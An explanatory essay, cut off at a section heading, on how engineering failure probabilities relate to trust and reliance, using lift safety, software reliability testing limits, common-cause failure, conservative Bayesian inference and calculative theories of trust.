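# Trust and risk estimation in engineering: why relying on a system is more than knowing its failure probability

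## Reliability, risk, reliance and trust: what each word means

Engineers describe a machine's safety with measured or calculated quantities, chiefly the probability that it fails and the harm a failure would do. Trust is an attitude that a person or an institution takes towards a machine, or towards the people who build and maintain it. Reliability engineers and risk analysts study the quantities, while philosophers, psychologists and sociologists study trust. Both subjects are relevant whenever somebody has to decide whether to use a system that could hurt them, and the question connecting them is whether a low enough failure probability settles that decision by itself.

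Someone who rides the lift to the ninth floor at work every morning can trust it without ever having thought about how often lifts fail. Someone else in the building, who inspects lifts for a living, can estimate that this one has a low failure rate and still take the stairs.

The passenger's habit is common, and in the United States it has been safe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Elevator accident kills woman in Manhattan; such events are rare* (2011), lifts there killed about 27 people a year over some 18 billion passenger trips, or about one death per 670 million trips. Even that rate overstates the danger of riding. The earlier *Deaths and injuries involving elevators or escalators (superseded)* (2006) put deaths from lifts and escalators together at about 30 a year, and 14 of those were people working on or near lifts. Some of these workers fell down shafts and were not making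 a trip. Both figures are dated, but they show how much a failure statistic depends on what is counted.

### What engineers measure

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines reliability as the "probability of performing as required" over a time interval and under given conditions (*reliability*, 2015). The conditions include how people use the item, the stress on it, its surroundings and its maintenance. A lift therefore has one reliability for a year of light office use with regular servicing, and a different one for a year in a crowded tower block without servicing.

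A reliability figure is also incomplete without a definition of "as required". Cooper's *How Many Breakdowns Are Acceptable?* describes a legal dispute in which the tenant's side counted 206 lift breakdowns in 2012 and the landlord's side counted 132. The tenant's list included failed light bulbs, power cuts and lifts that a fire alarm had sent to the ground floor. Cooper, a lift consultant, prefers to count only faults that leave the lift out of service and unable to answer any call.

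The failure rate, usually written λ, is the chance of failure per unit of time for an item that is still working. More exactly, it is the limit of the probability that a working item fails within the next short interval, divided by the length of that interval, as the interval shrinks towards zero. Electropedia's *failure rate* (2017) also allows distance or cycles of operation in place of time where those fit the item better.

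If the failure rate stays constant, reliability follows from it by a short formula, which NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out:

R(t) = exp(−λt)

Here R(t) is the probability that the item is still working at time t. Suppose the failure rate λ is 0.0001 per hour. Over 1,000 hours, λt is 0.1 and R is exp(−0.1), or about 0.905, so the item has roughly a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long. The mean time to failure is 1/λ, or 10,000 hours. R(10,000) is about 0.37, so nearly two items in three will have failed by then, though people easily misread the mean as a promised lifetime.

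A constant rate also means that the item does not age. If it has survived 5,000 hours, its chance of surviving the next 1,000 is the same 0.905 as when it was new. Real equipment often behaves like this for a long middle stretch of its life, after the early failures from bad manufacture and before wear sets in. Engineers call the whole pattern the bathtub curve. The formula fits the flat bottom of the curve but can mislead badly elsewhere. Cooper describes a lift that drove through its own brake. The makers of a contactor (an electrical switch) in its control panel had tested the type to destruction and put its average life at a million operations. At Cooper's estimate of 480 starts a day, that is 5.7 years, but the panel was about 20 years old and the switch was probably the original.

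Other equipment spends nearly all its life waiting, like the safety gear that grips the rails if a lift car overspeeds. A fault in it can stay hidden until a test or an emergency, so what matters is the chance that it has already failed when somebody needs it. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, teaching slides on safety systems, call an event that requires the system to respond a demand, and measure such equipment by its average probability of failure on demand:

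PFDavg = (1/τ) ∫ PFD(t) dt, taken from 0 to τ

where τ is the time between tests and PFD(t) is the probability that the equipment is in a failed state at time t after the last one. With a small constant failure rate this comes to about λτ/2, because a hidden fault has on average been there for half the interval. Suppose safety gear develops hidden faults at a rate of one in a million hours and an engineer tests it once a year, every 8,760 hours. Its average probability of failure on demand is then about 0.0044. If the car overspeeds once in ten years, multiplying the two gives a dangerous event about once in 2,300 years. Halving the test interval would halve the danger without any change to the hardware.

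For a function in constant use, such as railway signalling, Lundteigen and Rausand count dangerous failures per hour instead. "Failure probability" is the general term for the chance of failure per hour, per demand or per task, always under stated conditions. It is harder to determine how much testing is needed to support such a number than to define it.

### Risk, and what lies outside the calculation

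"Risk" has several technical meanings. Nickel and Vaesen (2012), in *Risk and Trust*, adopt three of those listed by Hansson (2004) in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. A risk can be a harm that is possible but not certain, as when somebody calls a fall down the shaft a risk of lift maintenance. It can also be the probability of that harm, or the expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by some measure of severity, often the number of deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the expected-harm meaning entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and some risk analysts now regard it as the only correct one.

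Expected harm puts very different dangers on one scale. A one in a thousand chance of killing one person and a one in a million chance of killing a thousand both come to 0.001 expected deaths. The equal figures do not show whether a reasonable person must be indifferent between the two.

None of the three senses covers uncertainty, which Nickel and Vaesen distinguish from risk using the example of a poker hand. If the game is fair, a player can calculate how likely the hand is to lose. The hand may also lose because the game is unfair, and the likelihood of that is much harder to estimate. They call the first possibility a risk and the second an uncertainty.

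Some figures make the difference plain. A player in five-card draw holds four hearts, throws away the fifth card and draws another. She has seen five cards, so 47 remain unseen, and nine of those are hearts. Her chance of completing the flush is 9/47, about 0.19. Now let her wonder whether the dealer has stacked the deck. Her full chance becomes

P(heart) = P(fair) × 9/47 + P(rigged) × P(heart if rigged)

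If she thinks there is a 0.05 probability that the deck is rigged, and that a rigged deck would never give her a heart, her probability of drawing one drops from 9/47, or about 0.19, to 0.18. The arithmetic is still easy, but she got the 0.05 from her impression of the dealer, whereas she got the 9/47 by counting cards. Another sensible player might have said 0.005 or 0.3 instead of 0.05.

Uncertainty of this kind is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge, whereas uncertainty about which card will be drawn from a fair deck comes from chance variation in the system itself. Outside games, the two are rarely so easy to separate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strictly known probabilities occur only in textbook cases about dice and coins that everyone stipulates to be fair. In practice, an engineer may treat a component's failure frequency as known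 when there is long and well-documented experience of its use. An expert's guess about a new type of component should not be treated as known, even if a report gives the same number for both.

This may be why the inspector takes the stairs. Like the 9/47, her failure rate is good as long as the maintenance log behind it was kept honestly and completely. In the dispute that Cooper describes, the contractor had not described the fault in 171 of 699 recorded breakdown calls. An inspector who has seen logs like that may accept the calculation but still doubt the data used in it.

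### Relying on a lift and trusting it

To rely on something is to act in a way whose success depends on it working. A passenger who leaves herself four minutes to reach a ninth-floor meeting relies on the lift, even if she isn't certain it will work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes the philosopher Richard Holton's view that relying on an event requires only planning on it, and people often plan on things they have doubts about.

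Trust requires more than reliance. Because existing accounts of trust conflict, Nickel and Vaesen choose a deliberately neutral definition of it as "a disposition willingly to rely on another person or entity" for actions that benefit or protect one's interests in some domain. The domain matters because trust is seldom general. A tenant may trust a lift company to maintain the brakes but not to send correct invoices. The word "willingly" matters more, because it separates trust from mere reliance. Someone who works on the ninth floor and cannot climb stairs relies on the lift every day, whatever she thinks of it. If she uses it only because she has no alternative, Nickel and Vaesen would not call her disposition trust. Counting the people who use a machine therefore measures reliance, and it takes further evidence to show that they trust it.

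Trust also involves vulnerability, because whoever trusts may suffer harm or loss if what they rely on fails them. Philosophers disagree about what else trust requires, such as an expectation of goodwill, and about whether a machine can be trusted at all. The second question is difficult partly because people design the machine. Nickel, in *Trust in engineering*, describes the user as trusting, through the technology, engineers she has never met and presumes to have designed it with suitable care. A passenger who says she trusts the lift may, if pressed, explain that she means its engineers.

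*Trustworthiness* is the set of properties that would justify trust. In a person, these are competence and a willingness to do what others count on them to do. Trustworthiness belongs to the one trusted, and it can be present when nobody notices it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates trust that rests on good evidence from trust placed in someone who is trustworthy. A tenant who reads a convincing but forged service certificate has good evidence for trusting someone who is not trustworthy. A passenger who has never thought about the matter, in a building with an excellent lift company, may be trusting someone trustworthy on very little evidence. For anyone who has to defend a decision, warranted trust is trust with adequate reasons behind it.

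Reliability is a property engineers claim for a system, while trust is an attitude a person holds. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers, draws the same contrast between the subjectivity of trust in AI and the objectivity of reliable AI. Trust and reliability can change independently. A mechanic who replaces a worn brake overnight makes the lift more reliable without changing any passenger's attitude. News of a fatal lift accident in another city may lead people to take the stairs even though their own lift hasn't changed. In Cooper's dispute, the number of people trapped in the lifts alerted the tenant, because staff had begun to say they were scared to use them. A tally that counts a trapped passenger and an empty stalled car as one breakdown each would not record what frightened the staff.

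A decision to rely can start from an estimate of risk or from reasons for trust. Nickel and Vaesen imagine hiring a company to dredge a harbour. The client could estimate the chance that the job spreads contaminated mud, or ask whether the company is competent, whether regulators watch it and whether it has a reputation to lose. Both approaches help the client decide whether to rely on the company for this job, and if there is little evidence for one, the client can turn to the other.

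### Three claims that people run together

"Trust is just reliability" can mean at least three things, and the evidence that bears on each is different.

It can mean that trust *is the same thing as* a probability estimate. The philosopher Karen Jones calls such accounts "risk-assessment views": we trust people when we perceive the risk of relying on them as low, and rely on them for that reason. We can test this claim about what trust consists of by looking for cases where a person's trust doesn't match their estimate. The inspector seems to be one. A defender can answer that her estimate includes the chance of a bad log as well as the failure rate, and that her distrust is simply the higher total. The passenger is a harder case for the view, because the defender has to say that she made an estimate without ever noticing it.

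It can also mean that people's trust *follows* reliability, rising when systems are reliable and falling when they are not. This is a psychological claim, which only observation of people can establish. It is easy to confuse with Nickel's advice that one person should trust another exactly to the extent that the other is trustworthy or reliable. That advice would be unnecessary if everyone's trust already followed reliability.

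The remaining claim, that reliability alone settles whether one should rely on a system, is false if taken literally. A one in a thousand chance of failure may be acceptable for the lamp in a lift car, but it is not acceptable for the brake. The version worth debating is that once somebody knows how probable a failure is, how bad it would be and what they gain by using the system, nothing more about its makers or the source of the estimate could give them a reason for or against relying on it.

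Someone could reject the first two claims and keep this one. They would hold that trust is a richer attitude than any estimate and that people's trust poorly reflects the facts, but that the inspector should still take the lift. Someone else could accept that trust is nothing but a low estimate of risk and deny that the estimate settles what to do, because a person may have good reason to use a system she does not trust. If the log is bad and she needs the job, the worker who cannot climb the stairs has good reason to use a lift she does not trust.

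## What a failure probability assumes and how far tests can support it

The inspector who takes the stairs doubts the maintenance log behind her failure rate. Even if she checks the log and finds it accurate and complete, it only shows how often this lift failed in past years. She still has to judge whether that record applies to next year, when the building may have new tenants and the lift a new control program. Every failure probability depends on conditions like these. Aircraft makers and railways also work to probabilities so small that no practical amount of testing can confirm them, even if all the conditions hold.

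### A function, a pattern of use and a fixed design

Software shows the conditions most plainly, because a program does not wear out. If it fails in some circumstances, it will fail again whenever exactly those circumstances recur, so it may seem odd to give it a failure probability at all. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper, grant that software is simply correct or incorrect "with respect to its specification". The chance enters from outside. People and sensors feed the program inputs in an order nobody can predict, and now and then one of those inputs reaches a fault. If each input has the same small probability p of causing a failure, and the program handles K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

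P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − exp(−Kpt)

This is the constant-rate formula for hardware again, with Kp as the failure rate λ.

The value of p depends on both the program and how it is used. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, describe a small safety monitor that always behaves correctly on inputs below 50 but may contain a fault that only larger inputs can reach. They assume a pattern of use in which small inputs are by far the most common and the chance that an input is 50 or more is 0.9^49, or about 0.0057, so the monitor fails on at most 0.6 per cent of its inputs. If a new customer's inputs tend to be larger, so that the 0.9 becomes 0.98, that chance rises to 0.98^49, or about 0.37. The upper bound on the failure probability is then about 65 times higher, although the program has not changed.

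Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the future mix of inputs must be identical to the past one, not merely similar. They imagine a program with a maintenance mode, which technicians enter by a special combination of inputs and in which the program stops doing its critical job. The developer reasonably leaves maintenance sessions out of the operating history. A customer's equipment then occasionally happens to send that combination, and the program fails each time, although its inputs otherwise match the history. They also report a real case in which a developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured the assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

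Hardware engineers can often allow for a harsher environment by adding a margin for heat or load. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, saw no equivalent for software, because nobody knew how to measure the stress an environment puts on a program. Engineers therefore could not convert a reliability figure from one site into a figure for another.

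A failure probability also assumes that the design stays the same. Repairing a program creates a new program, and the repair may have introduced a worse fault than the one it removed. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, hold that a reliability claim covers only the version that engineers tested, on the hardware they used. Under that rule, a lift company that updates its controller every three months would never have more than three months of evidence about the program it is running, unless it could show that the earlier evidence was still valid after an update.

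### Reliable and unsafe, safe and unreliable

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents in computer-controlled systems, has long argued that reliability and safety are different properties and a system can have either without the other. Reliability is about whether a system does what its specification requires, while safety is about whether anybody gets hurt.

Suppose a lift's specification requires the car to go to the ground floor and open its doors when the fire alarm sounds, and the controller does this in all of a million trials. If the fire is in the ground-floor lobby, the lift will carry its passengers down to it and open the doors. This meets the specification, so the reliability figure does not change. More testing of the same kind would not help, because every test compares the lift with the same wrong instruction. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software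 Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) favours doing so but concedes that his numbers do not cover mistaken requirements or the way people and software interact.

Conversely, a lift that stalls twice a week, always with the brake on and the car level with a floor, is unreliable but hurts nobody. Ladkin and Littlewood give a more technical example. A faulty sensor in a chemical plant briefly reports a high temperature, and the safety system fails to open a relief valve as it should. This is still a failure on demand, but it does no harm because the vessel was never hot.

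A designer may have to trade safety against reliability. A door sensor that stops the lift whenever its reading is even slightly uncertain makes the lift safer but also adds to the number of breakdowns.

Redefining failure only partly answers Leveson. If "performing as required" means "injuring nobody", then safety is reliability with respect to a better specification, and safety engineers do write separate requirements for dangerous failures. But somebody has to list the dangerous behaviours in advance, and whoever forgot about a fire in the lobby when writing the original specification may forget it again.

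### Two channels and one cause

Engineers seldom build a single component that fails once in a million demands. They combine two or more worse ones. Imagine that either of two separate control channels can stop an overspeeding lift, and that each fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail on the same demand is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's failures come from something that disables both: a flooded lift pit, a technician who misadjusts the two in one visit, or a wrong number in the specification they share. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The calculation becomes

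0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.00005

or about 5 in 100,000, which is some fifty times worse. Nearly all of the total is the shared part. Adding a third channel exposed to the same causes would not bring it below 5 in 100,000. Even if only one failure in a thousand had a shared cause, the combined figure would be double what independence gives.

Keeping hardware channels apart, with separate power supplies and separate housings, makes independence plausible for physical breakdowns. Software designers have tried something similar by giving one specification to several teams and letting the resulting programs vote. Littlewood and Strigini explain why such programs tend to fail together even if the teams never meet. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so when one program fails on an input, that is a sign that the input is hard and that the other program is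 more likely to fail on it too. In symbols, let θ be the probability that a team's program fails on a particular input. The probability that two programs both fail on an input is the average of θ² over all inputs, and

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Assuming independence gives only the first term. Suppose one demand in a hundred is hard, each program fails on a tenth of the hard demands, and neither fails on the rest. Each program fails once in 1,000 demands, as before. Both fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the probability if their failures were independent.

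Experiments support this. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known one, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson obtained 27 versions of a program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on average on 7 inputs in 10,000, and their failures coincided so much more often than independence would predict that the experimenters rejected independence at the 99 per cent level. Several versions may still be better than one. According to Daniels and Tudor, Les Hatton calculated from the same data in 1997 that a majority vote among three versions would fail between a fifth and a ninth as often as a single version. If the versions had failed independently at the average rate of 7 in 10,000, the vote would have failed less than one four-hundredth as often as a single version.

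Butler and Finelli also show that a long test can fail to expose a false assumption of independence. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of continuous running is less than a million hours, so the testers will most likely see no coincident failure and may conclude that the versions are independent. They would then calculate a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the true figure is about 10⁻⁷.

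### How much testing a small number needs

Suppose a system handles n demands, drawn at random from its real pattern of use, and fails on none of them. If its failure probability per demand is p and one demand does not affect the next, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. A tester can ask how large p would have to be for a clean run to be surprising, and may take "surprising" to mean a chance of 5 per cent:

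(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A system with a failure probability above 3/n would have less than a 5 per cent chance of handling n demands without failing. Statisticians therefore call 3/n an upper bound at 95 per cent confidence when a system has handled n demands without failure. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. Ladkin and Littlewood's tables use these same factors. Modest claims can be tested in practice. At 95 per cent confidence, a failure probability of at most one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 failure-free demands, which can be run on a test rig.

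For a system in continuous use, the same reasoning gives 3/T, where T is the number of failure-free hours. Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour then takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would take 342 years, if engineers never changed the design.

The 10⁻⁹ figure comes from civil aviation, which applies it to catastrophic failures. Littlewood and Strigini point out that it is less extreme than it looks. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets it still has about a 10 per cent chance of causing at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many systems.

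Butler and Finelli find the same limit on testing by a different argument. They calculate how long a tester would expect to wait for one failure of a system whose failure probability is 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. The expected wait is over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They say that budgets for such expensive equipment rarely allow more than ten copies. Even then, a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the probability.

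Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs, which matters for what later writers say. The testing time depends on how many inputs the system receives in service. At ten inputs a second, typical of flight control, testing takes 1.14 million years. If the system receives one input a day and a rig can run each test in a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.3 years, and at one input a month it takes 16 days. They set such cases aside because slow systems usually need more time per input and because their subject is real-time control. Protective equipment that responds only to rare demands is closer to the exception.

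A tester can also reduce the number of runs by proving part of the program correct. In Ray and Thakkar's safety monitor, an automatic prover establishes in one step that every input below 50 is harmless, which leaves 0.57 per cent of use in doubt. To bound the overall failure probability at one in a million, the tester then needs some 17,000 runs without a failure, sampled only from that remainder, instead of 3 million across all inputs. In their experiments, a tool using this method needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling. The saving depends on the prover being able to confine possible failures to a small region, and on someone knowing the pattern of use well enough to say what share of use falls in that region.

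### What debugging adds

Testers usually find faults, and fix them. One might hope that a record of steady improvement would support a stronger claim than a clean run of the same length. Littlewood and Strigini put this hope to the test with failure data from a military-style command and control system. After every tenth failure or so, a statistical model estimated the mean time to the next one. Some of their rows, with times in the units of the original data, are these:

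| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Running time ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37.0 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.1 |

The program kept improving, but each improvement took more running time than the last. Between the fortieth failure and the 130th, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Testers soon find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so they take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

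Butler and Finelli extrapolated a similar trend from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that rate of improvement continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs, but waiting for the last of the 23 faults to appear would take about 340,000 years. The other five programs would have needed between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the trend holds far beyond the data and that no repair makes anything worse.

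### What a clean run predicts

The 3/n bound describes how rarely a worse system would pass the test. It does not give the probability a passenger wants to know, which is how likely this system is to keep working. Calculating that requires Bayes' theorem, which an observer can use to update what she believed before the test to what she should believe after it.

Littlewood and Strigini give the calculation for an observer who begins with almost no opinion about the failure rate and treats every value of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, her belief about λ follows the density t₀ exp(−λt₀). Averaging the survival probability exp(−λt) over that density gives

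P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

An engineer who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it a 99 per cent chance of surviving another ten hours, an even chance of surviving another 1,000, and about a one in a thousand chance of surviving another million. A failure-free period of any length gives even odds of another as long, so she would have to observe a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

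An engineer rarely starts from ignorance, because she knows who wrote the program and how. Littlewood and Strigini therefore ask what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In the more favourable of their two worked cases, the observer must already have given it a 45.8 per cent chance. The test raises that only to 50 per cent, so she would have to justify nearly all her confidence by something other than the test.

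A firm's track record with a method can be one source of evidence. If the method has produced an adequate system in all ten of its uses, and we initially treat every success rate as equally likely, the probability that it will succeed next time is 11/12. That is good enough for most purposes but far too weak to support a claimed failure probability of one in a billion.

### A claim and the confidence in it

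"This system fails at most once in 10,000 demands" is a claim about the system. An assessor's confidence is how sure she is that the claim is true, and it can change while the claim stays the same. Engineers conflate the two when they report a failure probability without stating their confidence in it.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s. The software in the main protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but the experts could not agree that the evidence for this was strong enough. The engineers then reviewed the safety argument for the whole plant, which also had a simpler hardware protection system, and found that one software failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable.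 The regulators accepted this weaker claim about the same software, and extensive testing after the licence supported it with high confidence.

Bishop and colleagues noticed that some of the reasoning at the time ran roughly as follows: we are fairly confident of one in 10,000, so if we claim only one in 1,000, we can treat that as certain. They worked out when such reasoning is sound. Let an assessor believe, with doubt x, that the failure probability is no more than y. That is all she is willing to say. To be safe, assume the worst that fits her statement. If the claim is true, the failure probability is exactly y, and if it is false, the system fails every time. Her probability that the next demand fails is then at most

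y × (1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy

An assessor might be 99 per cent confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands. Then y is 0.00001 and x is 0.01, so the bound is about 0.01001. Her claim supports a figure of only about one in a hundred, because her one per cent of doubt is much larger than the failure probability she claims. To support a figure of one in 1,000 with a claim of one in 10,000, she would have to be 99.91 per cent confident in the claim. Very few people can tell 99.91 per cent confidence from 99 per cent.

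It is hard to accept that a doubtful system might fail every time, and successful operation soon rules that out. Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who is 99 per cent confident that a system's failure probability is below 0.0005. Before any test, the upper bound on the probability that the system fails on the next demand is 0.0105. After only 50 demands without a failure, the bound falls to 0.00057, because a system that failed often would almost certainly have failed by then. The bound can never fall below 0.0005, however many demands succeed, because the assessor has not specified how her belief is spread below that value.

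This reasoning is now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states the few beliefs she can defend and derives the least favourable conclusion consistent with them. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for predicting the outcomes of future demands and show how much more testing this caution requires. Suppose an assessor wants a 99 per cent probability that the next 46 demands will all succeed. If she treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, she needs 4,602 failure-free demands. If she specifies only a few probabilities consistent with that assumption, and assumes the worst about the rest, she needs 46,861 in one of their examples. A single failure during testing raises the totals to 9,229 and 52,320 respectively.

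They stress that what counts as conservative depends on the question. The beliefs that give the most cautious answer about the next 46 demands do not give the most cautious answer about the next 1,000, so an assessor cannot calculate one "safe" number and reuse it everywhere. The method also depends on the assumptions in its model of testing. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the assumption that test outcomes are independent, and Salako and Muhammad report from this line of work that even slight dependence can change the answer considerably. For extremely small failure probabilities, they offer no way to avoid relying mostly on the assessor's starting beliefs, which she has to justify.

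### Whether to put numbers on software at all

Daniels and Tudor think the whole approach is mistaken for most software. A program might add one to a counter each time it runs and give a wrong answer when the counter overflows on run 65,536. After 65,535 clean runs, a tester would put the failure probability below about 5 in 100,000, yet the next run is certain to fail. Similarly, a program that mishandles 29 February, if started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without a fault by the end of 28 February 2020. They add that we learn little about whether one copy will run for a year by running a million copies for an hour each, though the formula counts the hours equally.

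These examples are fair, and they all break the rule that the chance of failure must be the same on every trial. Ladkin and Littlewood, whom Daniels and Tudor criticise, also insist on that rule and warn that developers who just "put in the numbers" from their logs will usually go wrong. Both sides therefore agree that many published figures are worthless, but they disagree about whether a figure has any value once an engineer has checked the conditions.

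Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at their earlier paper and defended probability as the natural way to express doubt. Some engineers reject the numbers and call for better working practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini reply that calling one set of practices better means that systems built that way will have fewer accidents, which is a claim about frequencies. They count it as a merit of a probabilistic argument if it shows that there are only weak grounds for confidence in a flight control system before it enters service. Their reply does not justify any particular number, but it makes it hard to see how the critics could defend their own methods without making estimates themselves.

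They also denied having set a numerical limit. Other writers had credited them with the view that nobody could ever support a claim better than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, perhaps because the 1993 paper mentioned a British nuclear guideline with a ceiling of one in 10,000. They said the claims engineers can support depend on the system, the evidence they can collect and the state of general knowledge. Faster computers had already made much longer simulated tests practical, so the doubt was now whether the test equipment reproduces real conditions accurately and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

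Their most interesting suggestion concerns the "probability of perfection", the probability that a program has no faults. Careful design and mathematical proof aim to eliminate faults entirely, so success in them is evidence that a program may be fault-free, but poor evidence for a specific failure rate, such as one in 10 million demands. The difference matters over a long life. A system that fails once in 10,000 demands has less than a one in 20,000 chance of surviving 100,000 of them. If an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a program has no faults, she can give it at least a 90 per cent chance of surviving any number of demands. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find such a belief about a very simple program easier to defend than a belief in some tiny but non-zero failure rate. A single failure would refute it, though. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that nobody was collecting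 the obvious evidence on how often properties that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

Ashmore, who worked at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argues that engineers should use rough numbers where they can get them. In his example, an accident happens if a single component fails, with probability 10⁻⁵, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails with probability 10⁻². Analysts who cannot measure the program's failure probability often enter an absurdly low value, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes the single component look like the part to improve. If they can justify only 10⁻² for the program, the pair fails with probability 10⁻⁴, assuming the two fail independently. That is ten times the probability that the single component fails. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is therefore enough to change which part engineers work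 on.

Ashmore also shows that some programs are small enough to test completely. His laboratory's rig ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. A program whose inputs are three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags has about 134 million possible inputs, and a 32-core machine could test them all in under four hours. If such a program keeps no memory between runs, the 3/n bound is unnecessary because every possible input has been tested. Ashmore admits that many programs are far too large for this, and that continuously running control software still needs millions of hours of testing. A complete test also needs a specification to check the outputs against, so the lift controller that opens its doors on a burning lobby would pass because it meets its specification.

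## Trust as a calculated bet, and the objections to that view

A tenant deciding whether to rely on a lift company rarely has a proven probability to go on. She has to act on the best estimate she can defend, as a gambler does, and several social scientists think that trusting somebody is no more than this. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka, quoted by Nickel and Vaesen, wrote that "Trust is a bet about the future contingent actions of others."

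Another sociologist, Diego Gambetta, defined trust as the estimate that comes before the bet. On his definition, examined in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents* (Cohen, 2014), we trust someone when we think they are likely enough to help us, or at least to do us no harm, for us to consider cooperating with them. For Sztompka, trust is the bet made on the basis of such an estimate. People often treat these as a single view, but some objections apply only to the estimate and others only to the bet.

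### When the bet is worth making

James Coleman, a sociologist who borrowed heavily from economics, gave the rule for accepting such a bet. Let p be the probability that the other party performs, G what the truster gains if they do, and L what she loses if they don't. If walking away would leave her exactly where she started, she should rely on them when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

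pG > (1 − p)L, which gives p > L/(G + L)

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the bet is worth taking at any probability of success above one half. When the gain G is 1 and the loss L is 99, the probability p has to exceed 0.99. Over a hundred such bets at a probability of 0.98, a truster could expect to gain 98 from the successes and lose 198 from the two failures. An engineer would state the condition as a failure probability below G/(G + L), which here is one in a hundred.

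Even on the calculative view, then, no probability is high enough for every purpose. Someone with little to lose can rely on a person she is not very sure of. The threshold also depends on the alternatives. If taking the stairs is worth A to a passenger, the expected value of taking the lift has to exceed A rather than zero, and the threshold rises to (L + A)/(G + L). With the same G and L and an A of 0.5, that is 0.995. An inspector who is only going to the second floor, where the stairs are a good alternative, can therefore refuse a lift that she would take to the ninth.

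In Coleman's example, a Norwegian shipowner needed money to pay an Amsterdam yard for repairs, and a banker at Hambros in London agreed by telephone to lend him £200,000 without a contract or any paperwork. Coleman held that the banker both trusted the shipowner and was betting on what he knew of the shipping business. Suppose the bank stood to make £10,000 from the loan and the business that would follow, and to lose the whole £200,000 if the shipowner defaulted. The banker should then have lent the money only if he thought the chance of repayment was above 200/210, or about 0.95.

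Nickel and Vaesen describe a 1995 experiment that turned the bet into a game between two strangers, who each got $10. The first could pass any part of hers to the second, the experimenters tripled that amount, and the second could keep everything or send some back. A first player who passed all $10 and expected a fair partner to return $15 was risking $10 to gain $5, so she needed to think at least two in three partners were fair. The players were anonymous, played only once and could not punish each other, yet many first players sent money and many second players returned some.

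High thresholds take a lot of evidence to meet. Under the 3/n bound, a threshold of 0.99 requires about 300 performances without a failure, and hardly any client has watched one contractor finish 300 jobs. Krueger, Grüning and Aizenberg describe trust as a decision under uncertainty rather than risk, because the truster does not know the probability that the other person will reciprocate and can only estimate it roughly. The formula shows how to use p once someone has a value for it. Most of the objections concern where that value comes from and whether having it is the same as trusting.

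### Whose interests the other party serves

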